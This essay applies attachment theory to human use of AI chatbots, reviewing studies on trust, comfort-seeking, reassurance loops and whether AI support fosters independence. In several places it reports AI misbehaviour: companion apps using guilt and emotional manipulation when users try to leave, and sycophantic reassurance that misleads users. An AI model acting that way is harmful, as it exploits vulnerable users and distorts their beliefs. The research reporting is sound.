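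In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads people to use automation where it fails, and too little leads them to ignore it where it would help. If an assistant answers nine in ten of someone's tax questions correctly, a calibrated user acts as though one answer in ten is wrong, for instance by checking the answers where a mistake would be expensive. Calibration can also be more or less specific to particular tasks, because a system may be better at some than others. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition doesn't require the agent to have good will, so part of what they call trust is closer to the expectation people have when they rely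 on something.

The two accounts make different predictions about what should raise or lower a user's trust:

| Event | Attachment account | Automation account |
|---|---|---|
| A warm system makes a factual error | Little loss of trust, if it still responds well when the user is upset | Trust falls, at least for that kind of question |
| An accurate system replies coldly to a distressed user | Large loss | Little change |
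| The system is unreachable on one very bad night | Large loss, because the failure came when the user most needed a response | A loss that depends on how often it happens |
| The user becomes frightened | More use, if the user expects a good response | No change, unless the task or the system's performance changes |

Suppose Replika gives a user the wrong opening hours for a clinic, then apologises and asks how she is feeling. The automation account implies that she should now check its facts more often. She has lost very little trust in it on the attachment account, because it responded when she turned to it. In a 2016 experiment, Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice that gradually became less accurate. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, though the difference largely disappeared when the advisers also made humanlike attempts to repair trust. The main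 result supports the attachment account only indirectly, because a humanlike adviser isn't necessarily a warm one, and the participants had no history of turning to it for comfort.

Both accounts could be right about different expectations. A user can judge accurately how far to trust an assistant's facts and also turn to it for comfort, without being mistaken about either. Problems arise when the assistant's warmth affects what the user believes. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a review of research on these systems, warns that humanlike design can produce uncritical over-trust. Sycophancy makes this worse, because an answer that agrees with the user feels helpful even when it is false, and leads the user to expect more help in the future. Users often can't correct for this, since many ask a question because they can't judge the answer themselves. The same review notes that bonds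 with AI lack the cycles of rupture and repair that help make human relationships secure.

### Attachment style and trust in AI

If expectations carry over from people to machines, trust in AI should vary with attachment style. *Attachment and trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillath, Ai and colleagues, 2021) tested this in three studies before ChatGPT existed. In the first, people with more attachment anxiety trusted AI less. In the second, raising people's attachment anxiety lowered their trust in AI, and raising their sense of security increased it. In the third, reminders of security increased trust, but neutral cues and merely pleasant ones did not, so a good mood is unlikely to explain the effect.

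UCLA's *Are You Mistrustful Of AI?* reports that the sample was 178 women and 70 men, with a median age of 21.5, and that the researchers raised security through visualisation and guided imagery. Because the researchers manipulated security, the experiments are the best evidence that security itself affects trust. But the examples of AI given to participants were voice assistants such as Siri, medical diagnostic aids and self-driving cars. People don't usually confide in self-driving cars, and an anxious person has good reason to fear one.

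Wang and colleagues found the opposite result for anxiety when they surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25, measuring attachment with a 12-item questionnaire about romantic partners. After they allowed for age, gender and frequency of use, each standard deviation of attachment anxiety predicted 0.27 standard deviations more trust in ChatGPT, and each standard deviation of avoidance predicted 0.15 less. Together, the two dimensions explained about 11% of the variation in trust. Anxiety was more strongly related to emotional engagement, such as feeling relief after discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, than to trust (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), while avoidance was unrelated to emotional engagement (0.01).

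This study measured trust with a single question about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information. The question did not cover good will, so the finding concerns the kind of expectation that reliance is based on. Anxious users trusted ChatGPT more but were not significantly more worried about relying on it too heavily.

Wang and colleagues also analysed the conversation histories of 105 of these users, keeping only short messages (19,930 in total) to exclude most pasted text. Users with more attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31), more first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" (0.28) and more language about the future (0.28), but they did not send noticeably more messages (0.05). Avoidance was not reliably related to any of the language measures.

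In a third study, *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy surveyed 239 American adults who had never used AI for counselling. Participants read a short article about it and said how much they would trust it. Neither attachment anxiety (0.09) nor avoidance (−0.16) was significantly related to trust. After seeing Gillath's results, the researchers had predicted that insecure people would be less willing to try AI counselling, but anxious people were slightly more willing, with odds about 39% higher for each unit of anxiety. This effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. They suggest that reading an article may not have activated participants' attachment systems, which would hide the differences the theory predicts.

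These results probably differ because the researchers asked different people about different things. Gillath's participants judged AI in general, Wu's imagined a service they had never tried, and Wang's rated a program they already used often. An anxious person who finds ChatGPT untrustworthy is likely to stop using it, which would exclude them from a study of frequent users. The positive result in Wang's study may therefore apply only to anxious people who kept using the program.

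Any effect on ordinary use also seems small. Hsieh and Oh (2024), in *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction*, surveyed 322 users in English, Korean and Chinese and found no significant relationship between attachment style and how often people used ChatGPT, their main purpose in using it, or how responsive it seemed. They sorted people into three types, which discards information about how anxious or avoidant each person is and makes weak effects harder to find, though a strong effect would probably still have shown up.

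Attachment anxiety is more closely related to problematic use. Heng and Zhang, in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, gave questionnaires to 504 Chinese adults. Attachment anxiety correlated at 0.475 with problematic use, which they measured with items such as having tried and failed to cut down. Anxiety predicted problematic use among people who strongly tended to see the AI as humanlike, but made almost no difference among those who didn't.

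Heng and Zhang argue that anxious people form an emotional bond with the AI, which then leads to problematic use. In their analysis, this route accounts for about 39% of the total effect. However, scores for emotional bond and problematic use correlated at 0.80, high enough to suggest that the two questionnaires measure much the same thing. Trust doesn't seem to protect people from problematic use. One of the studies covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* found that people who saw AI as more trustworthy reported more problematic use.

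### Correspondence and compensation

Psychologists of religion asked a similar question about whether secure or insecure people turn to God, and in 1990 Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver set out two answers. According to the correspondence hypothesis, people relate to God as they relate to other people, so those who expect others to respond expect the same of God. According to the compensation hypothesis, people turn to God to replace unreliable people in their lives. Both hypotheses have some support. For example, secure people with religious parents tend to share their faith, while sudden conversions are more common among people with histories of insecure attachment.

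The correspondence hypothesis predicts that secure people will trust a chatbot readily, avoidant people will keep their distance from it, and anxious people will seek reassurance from it but doubt what they get. Gillath's experiments and the lower trust among avoidant ChatGPT users fit this prediction. So do the answers Hsieh and Oh got when they asked users what they would write to ChatGPT after a disappointing report. Avoidant users tended to state the problem briefly, while anxious users asked for comfort, and one began by apologising for bothering it. Yang and Oshio (2025), who developed EHARS, also suggest in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* that bonds with humans, pets and AI may share a common structure.

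Compensation predicts that people whose human relationships are insecure or lacking will use AI more and gain more from it. For *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates who were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT at least two or three times a week. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. The secure students used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and still took their problems to their partners. The avoidant students used it when they were too upset to approach a partner, and one admitted that it might be a "crutch" for avoiding vulnerability. Lin and Hou conclude that people bring their usual attachment style to ChatGPT, but the pattern looks at least as much like compensation, because the avoidant students told ChatGPT about feelings they kept from their partners.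 Seven interviews can't show which reading is right, especially since none of the students was anxiously attached.

A much larger trial gives compensation better support. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI support programme called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai reduced anxiety symptoms more in students with insecure attachment. On a 21-point scale, its effect was about 2.6 points for students high in attachment anxiety and 1.6 for those low in it. The gap was smaller for avoidance, with an effect of 2.4 points for students high in it and 2.0 for those low in it. Attachment style did not significantly affect how much students gained from group therapy.

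In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Shoshani and colleagues found that the number of messages students sent accounted for the extra benefit. Insecure, lonely and poorly supported students used Kai more, and heavier users improved more. The programme may have been giving these students something that other people weren't. Alternatively, students who were already improving may have found it easier to keep going.

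Many studies link loneliness and insecurity to heavy AI use, but *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that surveys taken at a single time can't show which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use of social chatbots, as we would expect if they were compensating. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, greater use also predicted more loneliness, so people who turn to a chatbot to compensate for loneliness might become lonelier.

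The evidence suggests that compensation better explains who turns to AI for support, and correspondence better explains how they behave towards it. Avoidant people illustrate both, since they trust ChatGPT less than others do but may still tell it things they would not tell a partner. Anxious people are harder to classify. They seek reassurance from partners, so seeking it from ChatGPT could be correspondence, or compensation for partners who don't provide enough. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) found that people more attached to AI were lonelier and more anxiously attached, which fits either explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record how available the people in a user's life actually are.

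### What attachment scores can support

One objection is that attachment style is too changeable and too poorly measured to support these conclusions. Wang and colleagues themselves describe it as only moderately stable and especially open to change in young adulthood, the age of most participants in these studies. A score from this year may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will use AI in three years. This matters less for studies that measure attachment and trust together, though using AI could itself have changed the attachment score. Gillath's experiments benefit from this changeability because they show that trust in AI changes when people's sense of security changes.

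Self-report is the more serious problem. When people fill in several questionnaires in one sitting, those who tend to agree strongly with emotional statements will do so throughout, which by itself creates correlations between the answers. This could explain all of Heng and Zhang's results. Wang's word counts and Shoshani's message counts are not self-reported, and both are still related to attachment. But the attachment scores still come from questionnaires, and Lin and Hou's students simply picked a label after a short briefing. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that attachment style has some relationship with trust in AI, but not to use a score to predict how much a particular user will trust it.

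### Security and believing what one is told

Trusting someone to come when called differs from believing what they say. *Young Children's Trust in Their Mother's Claims* (Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues, 2009) studied the link between the two in 147 children whose attachment to their mothers had been assessed in infancy. At about four and five years old, the children heard their mother and a stranger make conflicting claims, such as different names for a hybrid animal in a picture. Most children believed their mother when the picture fitted both claims equally well, but most believed the stranger when it fitted the stranger's claim better.

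The pattern varied with attachment. Secure children were especially likely to believe their mother when the evidence was balanced and the stranger when the evidence favoured the stranger. Avoidant children relied less on their mother's claims whatever the picture showed, and resistant children relied on them more. In the terms of automation research, the secure children had the best-calibrated trust, because they were willing to believe their mother but still took account of what they saw.

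Wang's results for ChatGPT are similar, with anxious users trusting it more and avoidant users trusting it less. The parallel is loose, because Corriveau's children were judging the person they were attached to, whereas Wang measured how adults feel about romantic partners and then asked about a chatbot. A closer test would give users a claim from their own AI companion and a conflicting claim from an unfamiliar system, and vary which one the evidence supported. If the pattern holds, users who feel secure with the companion will drop its claim when the evidence contradicts it, and anxious users will be more likely to keep believing it.

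## Safe haven: turning to an AI system for comfort and reassurance

A figure serves as a safe haven if someone seeks it out when a threat appears and becomes less distressed after reaching it. "Threat" here covers everything on Bowlby's list of triggers, not only danger. A man who chats with Replika every evening, however his day went, isn't necessarily using it as a safe haven. If he opens it in a panic and stays just as panicked, it hasn't served as a safe haven.

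### Comfort, information and distraction

A tenant who opens an eviction notice at ten at night might turn to ChatGPT. She could ask how much notice the law requires, ask for a quiz to take her mind off the eviction, or write that she is frightened and doesn't know what to do. Any of these could make her feel better. Information changes how serious the threat looks. A quiz distracts her, so her fear will probably return when the quiz ends. Comfort calms her while she is still thinking about the notice, and only comfort makes ChatGPT a safe haven. In real conversations, a chatbot will often combine kind words with legal information when a frightened tenant asks about housing law.

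A report of feeling better afterwards therefore doesn't show what helped. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that six in ten often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. Those who coped by scrolling rated it almost exactly as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Few people would consider that rating enough evidence that a TikTok feed is a safe haven.

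### How many people use AI for comfort

In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. The figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In May, YouGov screened about 4,000 internet-using adults and gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes (Rainie and Husser, 2026). The most common purpose by far was entertaining themselves, at 66% of those who qualified. Only 32% had discussed their feelings with AI, and 20% had used it for companionship when lonely. These groups make up about 9% and 5% of all online adults.

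The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people, matched to the British census, about companionship, emotional support and social interaction. De Freitas also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers.

| Respondents | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK public (UK AI Security Institute) | Emotional purposes, in the past year | 33% |
| | Emotional purposes, weekly | 8% |
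| | Emotional purposes, daily | 4% |
| US adults online (Imagining the Digital Future Center) | Any of seven personal purposes, in the past six months | 27% |
| | Discussing feelings | about 9% |
| | Companionship when lonely | about 5% |
| Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries (Gault) | As a companion | 33% |
| US teenagers (De Freitas) | Emotional or mental health support from an AI companion | 12% |

The headline figures of around 30% overstate how many people go to AI for comfort. A better guess for American adults is around one in ten, though the figure depends on how the question is worded. Half of the Elon respondents agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings", but only 32% had picked discussing feelings from the list of purposes. 51% of respondents, or about 14% of online adults, agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. *Do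 Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for this kind of support than think they help.

None of these figures measures how many users have a bond with AI. One Elon respondent described AI as a comforting companion when they lay down exhausted at the end of the day, which is close to what we would expect from Bowlby's list. Another vented suicidal feelings to AI because it would neither judge nor act, and added, "I don't feel a relationship with it."

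### Whether conversations with AI relieve distress

In an early study, *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users during the COVID-19 pandemic. They messaged 42 people who had recently posted in a Replika community on Reddit, and 12 agreed to take part. The other two respondents may have been the researchers, who also recorded their own experiences of the app. Most respondents had downloaded Replika because they were lonely and wanted someone to talk to. One was ill with no family nearby, and two had just been through a break-up. Many later turned to it when they felt anxious, lonely or bored.

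These accounts fit the first half of the definition well, since distress often came before the use. It is less clear whether the bond was an attachment. One man worked the opposite shift to his wife and talked to Replika because he missed talking to her, which sounds like a child settling for a less important caregiver while his mother is out. Another felt close to his chatbot during lockdown but became indifferent and rude to it once he could see people again. Xie and Pentina describe this as an attachment dissolving because the threat had gone. But Bowlby and Ainsworth thought an attachment persists when nothing is wrong, so this second man may only have been using Replika as a stopgap.

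Respondents also complained that words like "anxiety" and "depression" triggered scripted self-help messages, so the app could be least responsive when they were most distressed. That version of Replika relied on GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and today's systems are much better at responding to what a person has just written.

Experiments can show better than interviews whether the conversation itself brings relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to an AI companion or doing another activity. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-focused AI assistant. These last three comparisons help rule out that the companion only distracted people, that it only helped them put their feelings into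 words, or that talking to any machine would have worked as well.

The researchers also looked at why it worked and found that whether people felt heard mattered more than how well the chatbot handled the conversation, for instance by replying promptly, keeping track of context and varying its answers. People who talked to the companion daily for a week got relief each time, but De Freitas notes that the benefit didn't build up from one session to the next.

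These are good experiments on loneliness, but they test only part of what a safe haven does. The researchers assigned people to the chatbot, so they didn't observe who would have sought it out. Loneliness usually lasts, whereas the attachment system responds to something going wrong now. And if a stranger relieves loneliness as much as a companion does, the relief doesn't require an attachment.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li tested longer use with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted another first-year student chosen at random, some chatted with an AI "friend" built to be supportive, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards. The chatbot did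 no better than the journal. This surprised Li, who had expected it to do about as well as the other student.

De Freitas raises two objections. The students who texted each other had briefly met in person first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Both are reasonable, and the second matters because friendship depends on remembering past conversations. New students who text each other may also gain someone to sit with at lunch, which no chatbot can offer. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person. This could explain why feeling heard briefly lifts someone's mood but leaves them as lonely as before.

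The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. De Freitas and his colleagues found relief straight after a conversation, while Li looked for a lasting change and found none, and a separate four-week trial found no lasting benefit either. A safe haven doesn't have to provide lasting relief. A father who comforts his daughter after a nightmare has done his job even if she has another one next week. But attachment theory predicts some carry-over, because knowing that a responsive figure is within reach should make a person feel more secure even when they aren't in contact. Li's students had such a figure within reach for two weeks, with no measurable effect on their loneliness.

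Real stress is a more direct test of a safe haven than loneliness. In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021), Jingbo Meng and Yue Dai had people discuss something stressful in their lives with a chatbot or a human partner. Emotional support reduced stress and worry to the extent that it made the partner seem supportive, and the effect was stronger when the partner was human. So a chatbot can calm someone who is upset about a real problem, though the same support seems to help less than when a person gives it. The participants had no history with the chatbot, and someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might respond differently.

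The evidence is thinnest for severe distress, where Bowlby's account gives the most reason to doubt that text would be enough. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. If they are right, that is an important benefit, although they can't know what would have happened without the app. He also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. An app that usually comforts people but sometimes fails them in a crisis is a poor safe haven, because people most need a safe haven during a crisis.

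### Whether it has to be the same chatbot

If people are attached to a particular companion, a different chatbot should comfort them less. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a generic chatbot called Study Bot. At first, participants saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companion. By the third week, their views of the two had begun to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot.

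Attachment theory can explain part of this, since a working model formed in one relationship shapes what a person expects of the next. But three conversations with a plain chatbot leave very little time for an attachment to form, so some of what people see in their companion probably comes from their general ideas about AI. The study measured perceptions, and users might see two chatbots the same way but want only one of them when something goes wrong.

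In the Elon survey, 47% of those who used AI for personal purposes regularly used more than one chatbot. They may still have a favourite, just as children with several caregivers prefer one of them when badly frightened. It would be more informative to know which chatbot these people open when they are upset.

### How reassurance ends, and how it can fail to

When comfort works, the person no longer needs it, so the attachment system switches off and they go back to other things. Suppose a nurse comes off shift shaken by a mistake that harmed nobody. She writes to Claude about it for ten minutes, feels calmer and starts making dinner. Closing the app is a good sign that the comfort worked, and a better sign is that she doesn't reopen it an hour later to ask about the same mistake.

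Under hyperactivation, the attachment system stays on, so each reassurance wears off quickly and prompts another request. Clinicians call a similar pattern excessive reassurance-seeking. In a 1986 paper on health anxiety, Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick argued that reassurance can keep the anxiety going. A man who worries that a headache means a brain tumour asks his doctor, feels relieved, and then wonders whether he described the pain properly. Asking again brings more relief, so he learns to ask whenever the doubt returns. He never finds out that the fear would have faded on its own. Reassurance works in much the same way in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where asking "are you sure I locked the door?" can become a compulsion like checking the lock. Therapists often ask patients to hold off from seeking reassurance and relatives to stop giving it.

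A chatbot can easily keep this loop going. The man with the headache can describe it to ChatGPT forty times in a night, changing a detail each time. The conversation could also give him new worries, since a thorough answer about headaches will mention some rare causes. People can also consult a chatbot about their worries over using it. In the Elon survey, 20% of those who used AI for personal purposes had asked AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or dependent way. Asking once is sensible, but asking repeatedly is another form of reassurance seeking.

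Surveys like these can't show how common such loops are, because they don't distinguish someone who asks one question forty times from someone who asks forty different questions. The studies of attachment style are mixed. Heng and Zhang found a link between attachment anxiety and problematic use, as hyperactivation would predict, but Wang's anxious ChatGPT users sent hardly any more messages than others did. The year-long panel linked chatbot use and isolation in both directions, but one of its researchers, Dunigan Folk, told 404 Media that both effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be driving them.

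### Whether constant availability helps

Attachment theory and the clinical account of reassurance lead to different predictions about how a chatbot that always answers will affect an anxious person. If inconsistent responses cause hyperactivation, as attachment theory holds, consistent responses should gradually reduce it. In a 1972 study, Silvia Bell and Ainsworth reported that babies whose mothers responded promptly to their crying in the early months cried less later in the first year. Behaviourists, who expected prompt responses to reward crying and so increase it, disputed that analysis. The clinical account is closer to the behaviourists' view. If people learn to ask for reassurance because it brings relief, they should learn faster from a chatbot that is always available.

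Which account is right probably depends on what the person doubts. Someone with high attachment anxiety may doubt whether anyone will answer, and every quick reply is evidence that something will. The man with the headache is instead unsure whether he has a tumour, and quick replies can't settle that. On this view, constant availability should help people who fear being ignored and harm people who can't tolerate uncertainty, though some people belong to both groups.

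The trial of the Kai support programme offers some evidence for the hopeful view. People caught in a loop should send more messages and stay anxious, but Kai's heavier users improved more than lighter users. Kai had a therapeutic purpose, though, and a companion app that earns money from engagement may not work the same way. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when users tried to leave. These tactics interfere just when users should be able to stop seeking reassurance.

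Reassurance also has to be informative to last. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that her friend is angry with her, and she shows the friend's curt message to a chatbot. The chatbot would call the message harmless 95% of the time if the friend isn't angry, and 90% of the time if she is. If it calls the message harmless, the student should still put the chance of anger at about 19%. A blunt flatmate might also call it harmless 95% of the time if the friend isn't angry, but only 50% of the time if she is. The same answer from the flatmate should lower the chance to about 12%. A sycophantic answer may be soothing, but it gives the student almost no reason to stop worrying. In the Elon survey, 35% of those who used AI for personal purposes said that it sometimes agrees with them too much.

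Chatbots also keep offering reassurance when a person might lose patience. In 1976 the psychologist James Coyne described how depressed people ask those close to them for reassurance, doubt whether the answers are sincere, and ask again until the others become irritated and withdraw, which confirms the depressed person's fears. Many people value being spared that rejection when they turn to a chatbot. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 202 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found that constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance" were part of what attracted them.

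A tired partner who says "you've asked me that four times tonight" is telling the person something useful by pointing out the repetition. A chatbot could do the same within a single conversation if its provider trained it to. To recognise a repeated question across conversations, it would need stored notes, and a user who wanted a fresh answer could delete those notes or open a different chatbot.

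## Secure base: whether support from AI leads to independent activity

A child who has calmed down in his mother's arms usually climbs off her lap and goes back to his toys. In attachment theory, she is his secure base because her support helps him return to play as well as calm down. The best evidence that someone has a secure base is therefore what they do away from it. For a user of ChatGPT or Replika, that means what they do after closing the app.

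### The exploration-reassurance cycle

Ainsworth described an infant's trips away from his mother as alternating with his returns to her, in a balance that circumstances can tip either way. One round of the cycle goes like this:

1. The child is close to his mother and nothing is wrong, so his attachment system is idle.
2. Something new, complicated or changing catches his interest, and he goes to look at it. It mustn't be so sudden or strange that it alarms him.
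3. He gets tired, or a dog barks, and being near his mother starts to matter more than the toy.
4. He goes back to her, or only looks round to check that she is there.
5. Finding her available, he feels secure and sets off again.

Adults do the same over longer distances. A woman who wants to open a bakery talks it over with her husband, goes to see some premises, comes home discouraged by the rent, talks to him again, and rings the landlord the next morning to negotiate. Her husband is a secure base as well as a safe haven because she goes on to make that call after he comforts her. If she were seeking reassurance excessively, she would bring him the same worry about the rent every evening and never ring anyone.

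If she talks to ChatGPT instead, its provider can observe only half of the cycle, because the logs record each time she comes back but not whether she rang the landlord. A provider that measures success by how often people return will therefore rate a user who comes back every hour because she is making no progress above one who comes back once a week between viewings.

### How support can make people more independent

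In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the American psychologist Brooke Feeney proposed that people become more self-sufficient, rather than more dependent, when their partner accepts their dependence in times of need. She tested this in two studies of couples. She asked both partners about their relationship, watched them interact in the laboratory, varied the help that one partner gave while the other worked on a task of their own, and followed couples for six months to see how independently people pursued their goals. The results from the different methods all supported her prediction. *The Importance of Relational Support for Attachment and Exploration Needs* (Feeney and Collins, 2019) reports that people whose partners were available to them while they discussed an important goal were more likely to have achieved it six months later, and had become more independent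 over that time.

Feeney's paradox concerns a partner who responds to real distress or need, so it doesn't imply that doing everything for someone will make them capable.

In 2010 Feeney and Roxanne Thrush looked more closely at what a good secure base does when nobody is upset. They identified three features:

- Being available. The partner is within reach and responds if wanted.
- Not interfering. The partner doesn't take over or give advice that the person doesn't need.
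- Encouraging. The partner shows that they want the person to try and think the person can do it.

They observed married couples in the laboratory while one spouse worked on an unfamiliar task. When the other spouse gave this kind of support, the person doing the task was more enthusiastic, persisted longer and performed better, and their mood and self-esteem improved. According to Feeney and Collins, interference predicted lower self-esteem, worse mood and poor performance. Anxiously attached spouses interfered more and encouraged less, and avoidant spouses were less available.

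Most of these results are correlations, and doing well may partly cause the support, since it is easier to stand back and encourage someone who is already doing well. There is some experimental evidence for part of the account. In one study that Feeney and Collins describe, people who generally felt poorly supported did better on a difficult task when the researchers offered them support, while people who felt well supported did equally well with or without the offer. If AI systems have a similar effect, it should be largest among users who don't expect much help from anyone.

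Chatbots easily meet the standard for availability, and their training makes them encouraging, sometimes too much so. Avoiding interference is harder for them. A spouse who interferes has usually taken over uninvited, whereas a chatbot takes over because the user asked it to, or because it answered a request for a hint with a complete solution. It is debatable whether giving people exactly what they asked for can be interference. On Ainsworth's scale of maternal sensitivity, a compromise often scores higher than giving an older child what he asks for, which implies that doing so can sometimes be interference. But an adult has a much stronger claim than a toddler to decide which skills are worth having.

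### What a blanket can do

A 1975 experiment by Richard Passman and Paul Weisberg suggests that something can be a secure base for a person without caring about them. The researchers left young children in an unfamiliar playroom with their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy or nothing familiar. According to Passman's encyclopedia entry *Security Objects*, children attached to their blanket played and explored about as much with it as other children did with their mother, and they cried no more than those children did. The hard toy didn't have this effect. The blanket didn't help children who weren't attached to it, and they became more upset.

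The blanket supported exploration although it had no feelings about the child and never responded to him. An AI system that feels nothing for its users could likewise give them the confidence to try things. The comparison with children who were not attached to a blanket is also stronger evidence of a specific tie than most chatbot studies have produced, because the same kind of object affected children differently depending on their history with it.

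A pacifier seems to soothe almost any baby, while a blanket works only for a child who is attached to it. Halonen and Passman (1978), in *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother*, put 48 one-year-olds in a playroom with their mother, a pacifier or no familiar object. The babies generally played more with a pacifier than with nothing, though less than with their mother, whether or not their mothers had described them as attached to the pacifier. Replika could be tested in a similar way. If ten minutes with the app makes new users as bold as people who have used it for a year, its effect, like a pacifier's, doesn't depend on attachment.

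In *Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets*, researchers left 67 toddlers in an unfamiliar playroom with a stranger and their blanket. Toddlers who were attached to the blanket and avoidant towards their mother stayed longest, even longer than secure toddlers. They may have been relying on the blanket to manage distress that other children would take to their mother, much as the avoidant students told ChatGPT about feelings they kept from their partners. However, it is not clear that toddlers benefit from staying in the room longer, or that people benefit from coping without their partners.

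Passman notes that a blanket can be less effective than the child's mother in a particularly threatening situation. Children outgrow blankets. In a survey of the mothers of nearly 700 American children, about 60% of the children were at least mildly attached to a blanket at eighteen months, but only 16% were at just over five years. A blanket does not discourage a child from giving it up, whereas some companion apps appeal to guilt when a user tries to leave.

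In Feeney and Thrush's terms, a security blanket is available and cannot interfere, but it offers no encouragement. A chatbot can encourage people and help them with far more than a blanket can, but it can also interfere by doing the task for them.

### How to test an AI system

An AI system is a secure base for someone if its support leads them to attempt more and, in time, to do better without it. Both parts are necessary. Sycophancy alone can make people bolder; a man may put his savings into a weak business plan because a chatbot praised it. Someone who learns irregular verbs from a chatbot will do better without it, but they could learn the same verbs from a textbook, which is not usually considered a secure base.

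Babies in the Strange Situation explore less as soon as their mother leaves the room, but researchers don't conclude that she has made them less capable. Similarly, if a person's performance drops as soon as an AI assistant is removed, they may have lost practice at the task, but they may also miss the security it gave them or just be annoyed. To separate these explanations, researchers should observe what people try on their own while the assistant is still available, then test them without it some weeks later.

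Khan and Blagrove propose an experiment that would cover the first of these. It is based on studies of animals, including one from 2013 in which Lisa Horn, Ludwig Huber and Friederike Range gave dogs a toy that released food. The dogs worked at it for longer when their owner was in the room, even if the owner stayed silent, and a stranger's presence didn't have the same effect. In the version for people, participants would first spend long enough with an artificial agent to build up a history with it. They would then work on an open-ended or insoluble problem for a fixed time, over several sessions, in four conditions:

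- their own agent is absent
- their own agent is present but silent
- their own agent is present and encourages them without helping
- a matched but unfamiliar agent is present and silent

The researchers would record how long each person worked, how soon they first stopped, how many attempts they made and whether they started again after failing. They would also record how often, and how soon after a failure, the person checked back with the agent, such as by looking at it or speaking to it. If the agent is a secure base, people should persist longer when their own agent is present, whether or not it speaks, than when it is absent, and the unfamiliar agent should make no difference. A fifth condition, in which an unfamiliar agent encourages people, would help show whether encouragement from any agent has the same effect.

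This is a good design, and cheap, since a fixed camera can capture nearly everything it measures. Its weakness is that an agent that helped people recognise a dead end would score badly, even though persisting with an insoluble problem is not always sensible. The design also needs some adapting for chatbots. A robot can sit silently on the table, but a silent ChatGPT is just an open window on a screen, and participants would have to believe that it could answer them if they really needed it.

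### What happens when the AI is taken away

Several recent trials have measured how well people do alone after working with AI. They are directly relevant to whether using AI helps people do better without it, though none was designed to test attachment theory.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the three most relevant experiments. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution immediately. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried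 no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Task (participants analysed) | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer problems once it was gone. The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment corrected this with a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. The difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer statistically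 significant, so the evidence that AI made people give up is weaker than the evidence that it made them perform worse.

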